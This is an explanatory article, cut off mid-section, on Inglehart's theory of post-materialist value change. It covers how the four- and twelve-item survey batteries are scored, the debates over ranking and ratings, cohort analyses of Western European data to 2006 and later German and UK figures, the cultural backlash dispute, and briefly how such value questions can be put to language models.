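# Post-materialist value change in Western publics and the measurement of values in AI systems

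## What is post-materialism, and how do surveys measure it?

In political science, post-materialism means giving priority to self-expression, participation and quality of life over economic and physical security, such as stable prices and public order. People who put security first are said to have materialist values. The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart drew the distinction in 1971 to explain why young Western Europeans seemed to want different things from politics than their parents, and he devised a short survey question to measure it. Interviewers have since asked versions of that question in dozens of countries, and researchers have recently begun putting it to language models, the programs behind chatbots.

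"Materialist" and "post-materialist" describe what people want their country to put first, which differs from the everyday sense of "materialist". A pensioner who owns almost nothing counts as a materialist if her main worries are heating bills and burglary, and a rich collector of sports cars who cares most about free speech is a post-materialist.

### The argument of 1971

In *The Silent Revolution in Europe*, Inglehart argued that people pursue their goals in a rough order, attending most to the important need that is still unmet. His example is a man lost in a desert, who can think only of water. Once he has water he worries about food, and once he has food he starts to build up some economic security. Later he may buy things mainly to impress the neighbours. Inglehart thought that part of the Western European public had moved past this whole sequence. These were mostly young people from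 what he called the modern middle class, meaning people in non-manual jobs in the newer parts of the economy. They had grown up during the long boom after the Second World War and took economic security for granted.

The psychologist Abraham Maslow arranged human needs in a hierarchy in his 1954 book *Motivation and Personality*. Food and shelter come first, then safety, then belonging, esteem, and intellectual and aesthetic satisfaction. Inglehart applied this hierarchy to whole age groups. He expected Europeans who remembered war and shortage to care most about the lower needs, and those who remembered neither to care more about the higher ones.

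That reasoning works only if memories of youth still influence people later in life, so Inglehart added a second idea, that people tend to keep the priorities they form early. He gave the example of a miser who knew hardship as a child, escaped it through hard work and thrift, and kept hoarding long after it was necessary. He also cited party loyalty, which researchers had already found to persist from youth into later life.

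The two ideas later acquired names. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, sets them out as the theory's foundations:

- **The scarcity hypothesis:** people value most what is in short supply for them.
- **The socialisation hypothesis:** basic values largely reflect the conditions of a person's youth and change little afterwards.

The scarcity and socialisation hypotheses together predict that, after a long spell of prosperity, the young should be more post-materialist than the old and stay that way as they age. The country's average should then rise gradually as they replace their elders. If only the scarcity hypothesis were true, values would follow the economy up and down, and a bad recession would turn everyone back into a materialist. The socialisation hypothesis alone implies that people keep their early values, but it gives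 no reason to expect the young to be more post-materialist than the old, or less. Demographers call the people born in a given span of years a birth cohort. Generational replacement is the change in a population's average that comes from older cohorts dying and younger ones reaching adulthood.

Generational replacement changes a society's values slowly. Suppose that each year 2 per cent of a country's adults die and an equal number of young people come of age. Suppose also that 5 per cent of those who die are post-materialists, compared with 30 per cent of the newcomers, and that nobody changes their mind. The post-materialist share of the adult population then rises by 0.02 × 25, or half a percentage point, a year. Even with such a large gap between the generations, that is only five points in a decade. The change also starts late, because Inglehart estimated that it would take ten or fifteen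 years before the first people shaped by an era of prosperity joined the electorate.

Inglehart qualified both the scarcity and socialisation hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis depends on how secure people feel, and income is only a rough guide to that. He would not expect an especially post-materialist public in Kuwait, for example, because wealth there is unequal and government not very effective, so many Kuwaitis did not grow up taking survival for granted. A welfare state can make people feel as secure as a high average wage can. On socialisation, he claimed only that basic values become much less likely to change after youth, and in his 1971 article he called it "ridiculous" to argue that adults never change them.

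The theory is about security in childhood, which the 1970 survey did not measure directly. Inglehart used education as a stand-in, because in Western Europe at the time a child's chance of going beyond primary school depended heavily on the parents' means. But schooling may also teach people to value free expression, whatever their parents earned. Inglehart accepted that this was probably partly true and that his data could not separate the effect of schooling from that of childhood security.

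Post-materialism attracted wide interest because of its political stakes. Workers and the middle class had fought over goods that both wanted. Inglehart expected a new division between part of the younger middle class and most of the rest of society, and he thought he had already seen it in France. After the revolt of students and workers in May 1968, the working class moved on balance towards General de Gaulle's party, while the modern middle class, especially its younger members, moved to the left. He thought workers saw the disorder as a threat to the security they had only recently gained.

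In 1971 Inglehart called the two sets of values "acquisitive" and "post-bourgeois". He knew the second label was awkward, since the bourgeoisie had traditionally cared about political liberties too, but he argued that getting and keeping economic goods had been even more typical of it. By his 1977 book, *The Silent Revolution*, he had switched to the lasting names "materialist" and "post-materialist".

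### Four goals and two choices

In February and March 1970, interviewers in Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands questioned about 10,400 people over the age of 15. They read out four goals and asked each person to pick the two most desirable:

- maintaining order in the nation
- fighting rising prices
- giving the people more say in important political decisions
- protecting freedom of speech

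In this four-item battery, order and prices are the materialist goals, and the other two are post-materialist. Inglehart classed order as materialist mainly because he took it to be about protecting property. He doubted that many respondents in 1970 felt in physical danger.

Four short phrases are a thin basis for a theory of social change, so Inglehart argued that people's choices among them also predicted many of their other views. Averaged over the six countries, 16 per cent of those who picked order and prices (the materialist pair) favoured the student demonstrations of the time, against 71 per cent of those who picked free speech and more say (the post-materialist pair). That result isn't very surprising, since a demonstration is a way of speaking out. His evidence on European political integration was better, because none of the four goals mentions Europe. Integration had the clear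 support of 30 per cent of those who chose the materialist pair and 61 per cent of those who chose the post-materialist pair.

The wording has changed since. In the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys that began in 1981, interviewers ask which goal is most important and then which is next most important. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to some of that survey's variables, gives the standard scoring for the resulting post-materialism index. Two materialist choices score 1, one of each scores 2 ("mixed"), and two post-materialist choices score 3.

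A respondent who ranks fighting rising prices first and protecting freedom of speech second has chosen one materialist and one post-materialist goal, so she scores 2. She would score the same if she reversed the ranking. If her second choice had been maintaining order, she would have chosen two materialist goals and would score 1.

Now take an invented sample of ten people, Marta among them. Four goals make six possible pairs:

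| Two goals chosen, in either order | Type | Score | People | Score × people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order and prices | Materialist | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Order and more say | Mixed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Order and free speech | Mixed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prices and more say | Mixed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prices and free speech | Mixed | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| More say and free speech | Post-materialist | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | | | **10** | **18** |

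The mean of the index is 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8. Researchers also report a balance score, the percentage of post-materialists minus the percentage of materialists. Here the score is 20 − 40 = −20.

The mean and the balance score carry the same information, so a reader can convert between them when studies report different ones. If m, x and p are the shares of materialists, mixed respondents and post-materialists, then m + x + p = 1 and the mean is m + 2x + 3p. Substituting 1 − m − p for x gives 2 + (p − m). The mean is therefore 2 plus one-hundredth of the balance score, which in the example is 2 − 0.20 = 1.8.

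Real figures follow the same pattern. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021), an entry in the data catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, lists 31,024 materialists, 46,890 mixed respondents and 6,816 post-materialists. These counts give a mean of 1.71 and a balance score of about −29. They are raw counts of interviews pooled from almost sixty countries, so they illustrate the calculation but do not estimate any population's values.

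The same file has 4,835 people with no valid score. The balance is −28.6 if they are left out and −27.0 if they are counted as mixed. *Value Orientation (Inglehart Materialism/Postmaterialism Items)*, a guide from the German social science archive GESIS, warns that the ready-made index in the Eurobarometer files treats missing answers inconsistently over the years. In some editions of the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, the index counts everyone who failed to answer as mixed. Anyone comparing two years therefore has to check whether a change in the score comes from a change in how missing answers were coded.

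The scoring also discards much of the information in the responses. The four-item battery has twelve possible answers, counting the order of the choices, and the index reduces them to three values. The mixed category loses the most information. In the 1970 data, two groups that both score 2 differed widely in their approval of the student demonstrations: 28 per cent of those who paired order with free speech approved, against 51 per cent of those who paired low prices with more say.

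Averages discard even more information. A balance of −20 could come from the sample above, from a barely divided group of two materialists and eight mixed respondents, or from a deeply divided group of six materialists and four post-materialists. Someone who picked goals at random would choose the materialist pair one time in six, the post-materialist pair one time in six, and a mixed pair the other four times. A large group of such people would have a mean of about 2 and a balance near zero, so a middling average doesn't prove that respondents hold moderate opinions.

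If respondents in 1970 had chosen their two goals at random, a third would have picked one of the two unmixed pairs. In each national sample, between 44 and 53 per cent did. Part of that excess only reflects how popular order and low prices were, since two popular goals will often be chosen together, but this doesn't seem to account for all of it.

### The twelve-item battery

A 1973 survey added eight goals to the original four. In the twelve-item battery, respondents see three sets of four goals and make a first and second choice within each set. The middle set is the original battery.

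| Set | Materialist goals | Goals intended as post-materialist |
|---|---|---|
| First | A high level of economic growth; strong defence forces | More say for people at work and in their communities; more beautiful cities and countryside |
| Second | Order in the nation; fighting rising prices | More say in government decisions; freedom of speech |
| Third | A stable economy; the fight against crime | A less impersonal, more humane society; a society where ideas count for more than money |

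The longer index counts the post-materialist goals that a person puts first or second in their set. The right-hand column lists six such goals, but scores run only from 0 to 5 because the goal about beautiful cities and countryside earns no point. For example, a respondent might choose economic growth and more say at work in the first set, free speech and low prices in the second, and a stable economy and the fight against crime in the third. The score would be 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. If the respondent chose beautiful cities instead of economic growth, the score would still be 2.

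Published descriptions can be confusing on this point. For instance, the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings* labels all six goals post-materialist but then counts "the five". *World Value Survey Data* puts a star beside only the five goals that count toward the score, without explanation.

The likely reason is in the 1973 results, which the political scientists Hino and Imai (2008) reproduce in *Ranking vs. Rating*. Inglehart ran a factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many answers. Each item gets a loading between −1 and 1 that shows how closely it follows a dimension. Five goals were at the post-materialist end, with loadings from 0.43 (free speech) to 0.58 (more say at work), and all six materialist goals were at the other end, between −0.34 and −0.47. Beautiful cities was at neither. The goal was presumably included to represent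 Maslow's aesthetic needs, but people who chose it did not especially favor the other post-materialist goals. When Hino and Imai surveyed people in Japan in 2007 and corrected for the effects of ranking, it was again the only one of the six post-materialist goals that did not group with the others.

The longer index, which runs from 0 to 5, is finer-grained than the three-point scale and depends less on any single phrase. IHSN's *World Values Survey Official Aggregate 1981-2008* (2013) lists 212,376 people with a score on the longer index. About 12 per cent scored 0, only 2 per cent scored 5, and the mean was 1.96. If people chose at random, the mean would be 2.5, because each of the five goals would have an even chance of selection. A mean of 2 on the short index is therefore quite different from a mean of 2 on the long one.

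Most research on change nevertheless uses the short battery, because it was asked more often. According to GESIS, European surveys included the four standard goals in almost every round from 1976 to the early 1990s, but all twelve only in 1973, 1976 and 1988. Later rounds changed even the four-goal question. In 2003 it asked about priorities for "any authority (local, national or European)", and by 2010 respondents chose only between free speech and human rights on one side and fighting crime and terrorism on the other. The World Values Survey has kept closer to the older form. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) shows that its interviewers were still asking Americans about the aims of their country in 2017.

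### Ranking and rating

Both batteries make respondents rank the goals. An interviewer could instead ask people to rate each goal separately, say from 0 to 10, but they could then give high marks to everything. Inglehart rejected ratings because nearly everyone in his surveys favoured all four goals, while in politics, having more of one good thing sometimes means having less of another. It then matters which goal people would give up last, and a forced ranking makes respondents choose.

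What it cannot reveal is how much anyone cares. Imagine three people whose feelings about each goal we could somehow read off on a scale of 0 to 10:

| | Order | Prices | More say | Free speech | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 3 |

Ada and Chloe agree about almost everything, yet they score at opposite ends of the index. Ada and Ben have the same score, though Ben hardly cares about politics. Chloe, the post-materialist, cares three times as much about public order as Ben, the materialist. The index gets the order of each person's priorities right in all three cases, but it does not measure support for free speech or indifference to crime.

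Something similar happens with whole populations, because each respondent picks exactly two goals. If more people pick fighting rising prices, fewer must pick some other goal. The share picking free speech can therefore fall in a year of high inflation even if nobody values free speech less.

This dependence also causes statistical trouble. When people rank k goals, the ranks add up to the same total for everyone. If the ranks of all the goals have equal variance and every pair is equally correlated, each correlation must therefore be −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four goals and −0.09 for twelve. Psychologists call such data ipsative because each answer has meaning only relative to the same person's other answers. A factor analysis of ipsative data can produce two opposed poles from these built-in negative correlations alone. Inglehart admitted that his use of the method was "somewhat unconventional"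 but argued that with twelve goals the distortion was minor.

Ratings have the opposite fault, because respondents can easily rush through a list and give everything an 8. In one American survey from 1980, about a tenth of respondents gave all thirteen items on a list the same rating. Such habits create positive correlations between goals that may be unrelated, which was Inglehart's main objection when critics urged him to switch to ratings.

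Earlier comparisons had asked the same people to rate the goals and then rank them, so the first task could have influenced the second. Hino and Imai avoided this in an experiment after Japan's 2007 upper-house election by randomly assigning respondents either to rank the twelve goals or to rate them on an eleven-point scale. In the raw rankings, most of the materialist and post-materialist goals fell at opposite ends of one dimension, much as in Inglehart's own analysis. In the raw ratings, people who rated one goal highly tended to rate the others highly too.

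Hino and Imai then statistically corrected each set for its known bias. Materialism and post-materialism now appeared as two separate factors with a positive correlation, 0.42 in the rankings and 0.79 in the ratings. They concluded that the opposition between the two was an artefact of forced ranking combined with the wrong analysis. They added that Maslow's hierarchy gives no reason to expect such an opposition, since people who pursue higher needs still have the lower ones.

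The experiment is good evidence that people who care a lot about one set of goals tend to care a lot about the other, as Ada and Chloe do. It is weaker evidence against the index as a measure of priorities, because someone who badly wants both low prices and free speech may still have to choose, and the choice may still predict how they vote. The evidence also comes from one country, with 522 usable rankings and 811 usable ratings, and the corrected figures depend on the assumptions behind the corrections. Other researchers have sided with Inglehart. A 1998 analysis by Stefan Sacchi, which also corrected for the built-in correlations, found no methodological reason to avoid rankings when the researcher wants to measure priorities. Critics have kept up a separate dispute for decades over whether materialism and post-materialism form one dimension or two.

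### Generations, ages and bad years

Inglehart's theory is about change over time, which a single survey can't show. Suppose a survey in 1970 finds a balance score of 0 among people aged 20 and −40 among people aged 45. (These figures are invented, but real surveys that year found the young far more post-materialist than the old.) Three kinds of effect could be at work, and a second survey in 1995, when the 20-year-olds of 1970 have turned 45, helps to tell them apart.

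A **cohort effect** is a lasting difference between people born at different times. If this is the only effect, the people who scored 0 at age 20 still score 0 at age 45, and the country's average score changes as they replace older people.

A **life-cycle effect** comes from growing older. Mortgages, children and ageing parents might make anyone care more about low prices and safe streets. In that case, the former 20-year-olds would have fallen to −40 by 1995, the new 20-year-olds would score 0, and the country's overall score would be unchanged.

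A **period effect** is caused by current conditions and affects every age group at once. Suppose soaring prices in 1995 lower everyone's score by 15 points. The former 20-year-olds then score −15, and they return to 0 when inflation eases. A researcher who had only the earlier survey and the 1995 one could easily mistake the drop for the start of a shift toward materialism in middle age.

Inglehart's theory requires strong cohort effects and weak life-cycle effects. It also allows for period effects, because the scarcity hypothesis implies that a recession will make everyone a little more anxious for a while. Inglehart says that separating the three requires surveys at many points over a long span of years, with samples large enough to divide into six or seven cohorts. Even with such data, a person's age always equals the survey year minus the year of birth, so if all three effects were linear,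 no number of surveys could separate them without some outside assumption. In practice, researchers rely on the fact that recessions and bursts of inflation are temporary, while birth years are fixed. Inglehart's 1981 article *Post-Materialism in an Environment of Insecurity* was an early attempt to separate the effects, and attributed the age gap far more to generations than to ageing.

### Reliability and validity

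A measuring instrument is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing give the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilos now and 74 a minute later is unreliable, and so is a survey question that the same person answers differently from one week to the next even though their views haven't changed.

An instrument is valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A scale that always reads four kilos too high is reliable but gives the wrong weight. Similarly, a values question would be invalid if the answers consistently tracked something else, such as last month's prices.

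How a survey is conducted can change the post-materialism index even when the public's values stay the same. Marcus (2009), in *Der Einfluss von Erhebungsformen auf den Postmaterialismus-Index*, compared 99 German surveys that had all used the question in face-to-face interviews. After he allowed for respondents' birth years and the year of the survey, the share of post-materialists still differed between surveys by more than chance would produce. Part of the variation came from which firm did the interviewing and how it picked respondents. Post-materialists tend to have more education, and Marcus suspected that they spend more time away from home, which would make them harder to reach. In five surveys that recorded the number of contact attempts, the share of post-materialists rose with each extra attempt, so interviewers who give up early will find a smaller share.

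German questionnaires also differed in how they introduced the four goals. Some asked for personal preferences, while others mentioned a public debate about the country's aims for the next ten or fifteen years, which invites people to answer more like experts than like citizens saying what they want.

### What a language model is

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that its predictions come closer to what people actually wrote. Human raters then compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model further to make the preferred kind more likely. Several companies also train their models to follow written rules about how to behave. When a user sends a question, known as a prompt, the program picks a next word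 at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is finished. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions. Researchers can give a model the four-item battery many times and score each reply 1, 2 or 3, just as they would score Marta's. But a model has no birth year or childhood, so researchers cannot use the socialisation hypothesis to predict its score. Any leaning has to come from the training text, the later adjustments or the wording of the prompt.

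## Did the values of Western publics change as Inglehart predicted?

Western Europeans did become more post-materialist after 1970, and most of the change came from generational replacement, as Inglehart had predicted. By 2006, however, the youngest adults were no more post-materialist than their parents' generation. The trend since then is harder to establish.

### The age gap in 1970

In the six countries of the 1970 survey, materialists outnumbered post-materialists by more than 12 to 1 among people aged 65 and over. Among those aged 18 to 25, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, Inglehart (2008) checked whether the values of this youngest group had lasted as its members approached sixty.

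The ratio of 12 to 1 is imprecise because post-materialists were so rare among the old that a few extra interviews could change it a lot. Later in the same article, Inglehart gives 21 to 1 for the oldest cohort in the early 1970s. If 48 per cent of a group are materialists, the ratio is 12 to 1 when 4 per cent are post-materialists and 21 to 1 when 2.3 per cent are, but the balance score only moves from −44 to about −46. The balance score is therefore the more reliable measure, and Inglehart used it to follow the cohorts.

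The 1970 survey alone could not show whether the gap between age groups reflected ageing, which would leave the country's average unchanged, or lasting differences between cohorts. Inglehart reasoned that if cohorts keep their values, materialists must have outnumbered post-materialists by at least ten to one among all adults in the 1930s, and the two groups should become equal in size in the four decades after 1970 as the four oldest cohorts died. He set out this reasoning in 2008, when the outcome was already known. In 1971 he had made a vaguer forecast of a gradual shift as younger generations replaced older ones.

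### Following the cohorts to 2006

Inglehart pooled surveys from the six countries to get large samples. The Eurobarometer supplied data for almost every year up to 1997, and the World Values Survey and its European counterpart covered 1999 and 2006. He grouped respondents into birth cohorts, most spanning ten years, and plotted each cohort's balance score over time.

Ageing would make every cohort's line slope downwards on this chart. Lasting cohort differences would keep the lines roughly level, apart from temporary dips in bad years, with younger cohorts above older ones.

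The lines dipped and recovered together, mostly in step with inflation, but they did not slope downwards. Most cohorts ended the 35 years slightly more post-materialist than they began. People born between 1946 and 1955 were at most 24 at the start and between 51 and 60 at the end, and taking on mortgages and raising children had not made them materialists. Inglehart had already reported signs of this in *Post-Materialism in an Environment of Insecurity*. The recession of the mid-1970s had temporarily lowered scores, but the former student radicals kept their priorities as they began their careers. Many became young technocrats, and they provided the core support for the environmental and anti-nuclear movements.

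The dips also fit evidence from outside these six countries. *A Refined Inglehart Index of Materialism and Postmaterialism* corrects national averages in Europe, Asia and South America for inflation and crime. Low inflation and low crime raised the index significantly. A trend towards post-materialism remained after the correction, and economic growth alone could not explain it.

Inglehart's conclusion that there was "no evidence whatever of life-cycle effects" is a little too strong. Ageing could have made every cohort less post-materialist while decades of rising prosperity made them all more so by the same amount, and the lines would still have been level. Deaths could also have hidden a small effect. Better-off people tend to live longer and to be more post-materialist, so an old cohort's average can rise as its poorer members die, even if nobody changes their mind. This matters little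 for people in their fifties, but it may raise the averages of the oldest cohorts.

Comparing countries helps with the first problem. Using data from forty nations, Inglehart and the political scientist Paul Abramson found that the young were more post-materialist than the old in societies that had seen substantial economic growth. The gap also tended to be larger where growth had been greater. If aging alone made people materialist, the gap should appear whether or not the economy had grown.

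### Why the generations differed

The level lines for each generation show that the differences between generations lasted, but not what caused them. In 1993 the political scientists Raymond Duch and Michaell Taylor analysed Eurobarometer surveys from 1973 to 1984 and concluded that education mattered overwhelmingly, while economic conditions in a respondent's youth had no effect. If they were right, the postwar expansion of schooling could have produced the age gap even if childhood security had no effect.

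Abramson and Inglehart objected that Duch and Taylor had left out everyone born before the Second World War, including the people who had known the worst deprivation. Duch and Taylor added the older cohorts and reported that their results hardly changed.

A better reply drew on people who had gone to school under dictatorships. Among Germans educated under Hitler and Italians educated under Mussolini, those with more schooling were still more post-materialist. Fascist schools did not teach students to value free speech, so Abramson and Inglehart suggested that the more educated had come from more secure homes. This is a good argument against the idea that schools simply taught post-materialism, but a weaker one against the possibility that education leads to safer jobs, which then change people's priorities.

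Two surveys from the early 1970s bear on that possibility because interviewers also asked respondents about their father's occupation and income while they were growing up. Respondents' values correlated somewhat more strongly with their father's position than with their own, as the socialisation hypothesis implies, although people don't remember their fathers' earnings very reliably. The political scientist Russell Dalton used a 1973 survey of seven countries to estimate when the formative period falls, and found that economic conditions around the age of ten mattered most.

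So childhood security probably contributed to the gap, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the gap lasted.

### How much came from replacement

In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered post-materialists four to one in the six European countries taken together and three to one in the United States. By 2006, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists in Western Europe and outnumbered them two to one in the United States.

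Inglehart reports a substantial shift in every country he could follow to 2006. The 2006 survey did not cover Belgium, the only one of eight countries where he and Abramson had earlier found no trend. When he pooled the countries to plot each cohort's values over time, he reused Belgian answers from 1999. This can have made little difference, because Belgians were only 4 per cent of the combined population.

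In 1995 Abramson and Inglehart estimated how much of the earlier part of this shift came from replacement. Between 1970 and 1992 the balance score of the six European publics rose by 19 points, and about 40 per cent of the adult population was new by the end. Their method starts from the fact that a public's balance score is the average of its cohorts' scores, weighted by size:

B = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + …

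Here b is the balance score of a cohort and w is its share of the adult population. The total can rise because people within cohorts change their minds, which alters the b's, or because young cohorts replace old ones, which alters the w's. Abramson and Inglehart asked what would have happened if nobody had died or come of age and only the b's had changed. To do this, they had to make an assumption about how people who had died by 1992 would have answered that year.

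The score would then have risen by only 2 points. Replacement accounted for the other 17, about nine-tenths of the total. This also explains why the public as a whole moved further than any single cohort. Each tracked cohort became a little more post-materialist, but most of the change came from the departure of people with very low scores.

A rough check supports the estimate. If replacing 40 per cent of adults raised the score by 17 points, the newcomers must have scored about 17 ÷ 0.40, or 42 points, higher than the people they replaced. In 1970 about half of all respondents chose either two materialist or two post-materialist goals. If the same was true of those over 65, their ratio of 12 to 1 means about 46 per cent were materialists and 4 per cent post-materialists, a balance of −42. The youngest group's balance was just above zero, so the gap between the youngest and oldest was close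 to the 42 points required.

The nine-tenths share attributed to generational replacement depends on which years are compared, because replacement adds to the total steadily while inflation moves everyone's score up and down. If high inflation had temporarily lowered all scores by 5 points in 1992, the total shift would have been 14 points, less than the 17 that replacement added. It is safer to say that replacement added about 17 points in 22 years and that the changes among people who were already adults roughly cancelled out. Separately, some critics attribute part of the trend to the wording of the question.

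### The generations converge

The same cohort lines show the change slowing. People born between 1956 and 1965 were clearly more post-materialist than those born in the ten years before them, but the next two cohorts, born between 1966 and 1985, were not. In 2006 all four post-war cohorts had balance scores of about +5, and the youngest two were, if anything, slightly below the others. Only the two surviving pre-war cohorts still contained more materialists than post-materialists. The gap between the oldest and youngest cohorts had shrunk to less than half its 1970 size.

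A score of +5 means that materialists and post-materialists were almost equal in number, so there was still plenty of room for further change. Inglehart attributed the slowdown to security no longer rising. Inequality had absorbed most of the economic growth, governments had cut back the welfare state, and many young people could not find work.

That explanation follows from the scarcity hypothesis, but Inglehart offered it after seeing the result, and he did not measure how secure the younger cohorts had felt as children. It also changes the theory's prediction. On his later account, post-materialism should level off in a rich country once the pre-war cohorts have died, if each later generation grows up about as secure as the last. A reader of *The Silent Revolution* might have expected it to keep spreading in any rich country. Dalton doubted this as early as 1977, when he argued that post-materialism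 would grow more slowly than Inglehart forecast and that "revolution" was too strong a word.

### After 2006

Germany has comparable surveys from before and after the point where Inglehart's analysis ends. In *Wertewandel*, Kroh used a German panel study to show that the share of post-materialists among West Germans rose between 1986 and 2006. Later figures for the whole country come from three World Values Survey catalogue entries: *Post-materialist index (4-item)* (2021) for 2006, a second entry with the same title (2021) for 2013, and *Post-Materialist index 4-item* (2023) for 2017–18. The percentages below exclude people without a valid score.

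| Germany | Materialist | Mixed | Post-materialist | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 23.2% | 59.6% | 17.2% | −6 |
| 2013 | 17.8% | 58.5% | 23.7% | +6 |
| 2017–18 | 7.4% | 53.4% | 39.2% | +32 |

Generational replacement cannot explain the jump of 26 points after 2013, so this table is not proof that the silent revolution had started again. At the pace of 1970 to 1992, about 9 per cent of adults are replaced in five years. Balance scores run from −100 to +100, so even if every adult who died had been a materialist and every newcomer a post-materialist, the score would have risen by only 18 points (0.09 × 200).

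Either many German adults changed their priorities within five years, or the surveys reached different kinds of people. A real change is plausible because German prices were rising by less than 2 per cent a year at the time, and low inflation tends to raise the index. But the samples may also have differed, since these are raw counts without the weights that correct for over-represented groups, and Marcus found that fieldwork methods alone can shift the German figures.

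The rest of Western Europe did not necessarily follow Germany. The World Values Survey's Dutch entry (2021) gives a mean of 1.90 for the Netherlands in 2012. This converts to a balance score of −10, which means materialists still outnumbered post-materialists there 42 years after the first survey.

The inflation that began in 2021 should be a good test of the theory. Inglehart would expect scores to fall in every cohort and then recover. World Values Survey interviewers questioned 3,056 adults across the UK during the surge, between March and September 2022, according to King's College London's *What the world thinks about work* (2023). Inflation reached a 40-year high of 9.6 per cent that October, on the measure that includes homeowners' housing costs.

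A low score in 2022 would not show whether the fall was temporary or lasting, which depends on whether scores later recover. The combined series from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study stops in 2022, as listed in *Post-Materialist index 4-item*, a catalogue from the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg. Two other surveys are better placed to show any recovery. ALLBUS, the German general social survey, interviewed people again in 2023, and the Policy Institute at King's, in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, announced funding for another British wave in 2026.

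In some countries, even 2026 may be too early to measure a recovery. In October 2026, PBS News reported on a survey about national decline in which 47 per cent of Americans were feeling real pain from rising prices, a sharp increase from previous years. An American survey taken now could record a second dip instead of a recovery from the first.

Any lasting effect would take even longer to appear. If Dalton was right that conditions around the age of ten matter most, the effect would be strongest in people who were ten in 2022, who will not turn 18 until 2030.

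### Did value change provoke a backlash?

While the generations were converging on the post-materialism index, parties promising order, tradition and tight borders were gaining votes in much of Europe. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), the Harvard political scientist Pippa Norris and Inglehart argued that value change itself had caused this. They thought that the spread of university education, the move to cities and growing ethnic diversity had made each generation more socially liberal than the last. As older conservatives lost their majority, societies reached a "tipping point" at which many of these conservatives turned to authoritarian populists, politicians who claim to speak for the people against a corrupt elite and promise to restore the old order. Older people also vote more often than the young, which gave their reaction disproportionate weight at elections. A note on the book from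 the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) restates the claim in the older terms, with materialists leaning towards authoritarianism when they feel that their values are under threat.

The theory depends on a wide gap between generations, but the gap on post-materialism had shrunk by more than half. Norris and Inglehart relied on other questions, including some about homosexuality, immigration and European integration, and generations had differed greatly on some of these. In 1981, in five of the six countries (all except Belgium), 75 per cent of people aged 65 and over said that homosexuality was never justifiable, compared with 34 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. Among all adults the figure fell from 44 per cent in 1981 to 21 per cent in 2006. Researchers agree that attitudes like this changed enormously, but dispute whether older people's resistance to the change explains the populist vote.

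Schäfer (2022), in *Cultural Backlash? How (Not) to Explain the Rise of Authoritarian Populism*, reanalysed the evidence for Norris and Inglehart's theory of cultural backlash and found little support for it. Norris and Inglehart had rescaled the answers so that the average was zero, which puts the old and the young on opposite sides of zero however small the difference between them. On the original scale, the average member of every generation agreed that gay people should be free to live as they wish. On a scale of authoritarian values from 0 to 100, Norris and Inglehart's own estimates were 69.3 for people born before 1946 and 62.9 for those born between 1980 and 1996. Schäfer interpreted this as a difference of degree rather than the cultural conflict they had described.

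He was right about the rescaling, but small differences in averages can matter more than he allowed. Populist parties often need only a minority of voters, and that minority may come from the extremes. Suppose scores within each generation follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). A six-point gap between the averages would then put about 15 per cent of the oldest generation above 85, compared with 7 per cent of the youngest, so strong authoritarians would be about twice as common among the old.

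The voting results are a bigger problem for the theory. Norris and Inglehart scored parties from 0 to 100 for authoritarianism and, separately, for populism. The oldest generation chose slightly more authoritarian parties than the youngest (52.0 against 49.2), but the young chose more populist ones, by about 4 points in the fullest analysis. Norris and Inglehart reported this and replied, in effect, that populism can be combined with progressive appeals that attract the young. That is true of some left-wing parties, but it is also a reason to analyse the authoritarian populists separately, which they had not done.

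Schäfer used newer European data and counted a party as authoritarian-populist only if it scored above 50 on both scales. Support for such parties hardly differed between generations. When he added the other variables from Norris and Inglehart's models, each generation was more likely to vote for these parties than the one before it.

That last result deserves less weight because the added variables include authoritarian values and attitudes to immigration. The theory holds that older people vote for populists because of such attitudes, so comparing old and young voters who share them removes the difference that should explain their votes. The simpler comparison, without these variables, is a fairer test of Norris and Inglehart's theory, but it still doesn't show older generations turning to authoritarian populists in large numbers.

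Schäfer did not reject cultural explanations altogether. In his analysis, as in many earlier ones, people who opposed immigration were more likely to vote for these parties, but people of all ages can oppose immigration. *The Cultural Origins of Populism* (2025), a later comparison of several cultural explanations, likewise concludes that a generational divide in values is relevant only in specific cases. If authoritarian populism were mainly a backlash among older people, generational replacement would slowly weaken it, but Schäfer's results give no reason to expect that.

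## Does the index record lasting values, or the economy of the day?

The index records some of both. The gap between generations in 1970 was still visible after three decades of booms and recessions, so the answers cannot depend only on the state of the economy. But a respondent's score varies with current inflation, with the worries that the questionnaire lets her express, and to some extent by chance. Critics have spent decades trying to work out how much of the score remains once these influences are removed.

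### Jobs instead of prices

"Fighting rising prices" is the only goal in the four-item battery that names an economic problem. It suited the 1970s, when inflation was high. In the early 1980s, inflation fell steeply in much of Western Europe while unemployment rose. A worker who was worried about losing her job but not about prices could not express that worry, and had to choose among order, more say and free speech. Since a materialist score requires choosing both order and prices, anyone who does not choose prices can only score 2 (mixed) or 3 (post-materialist).

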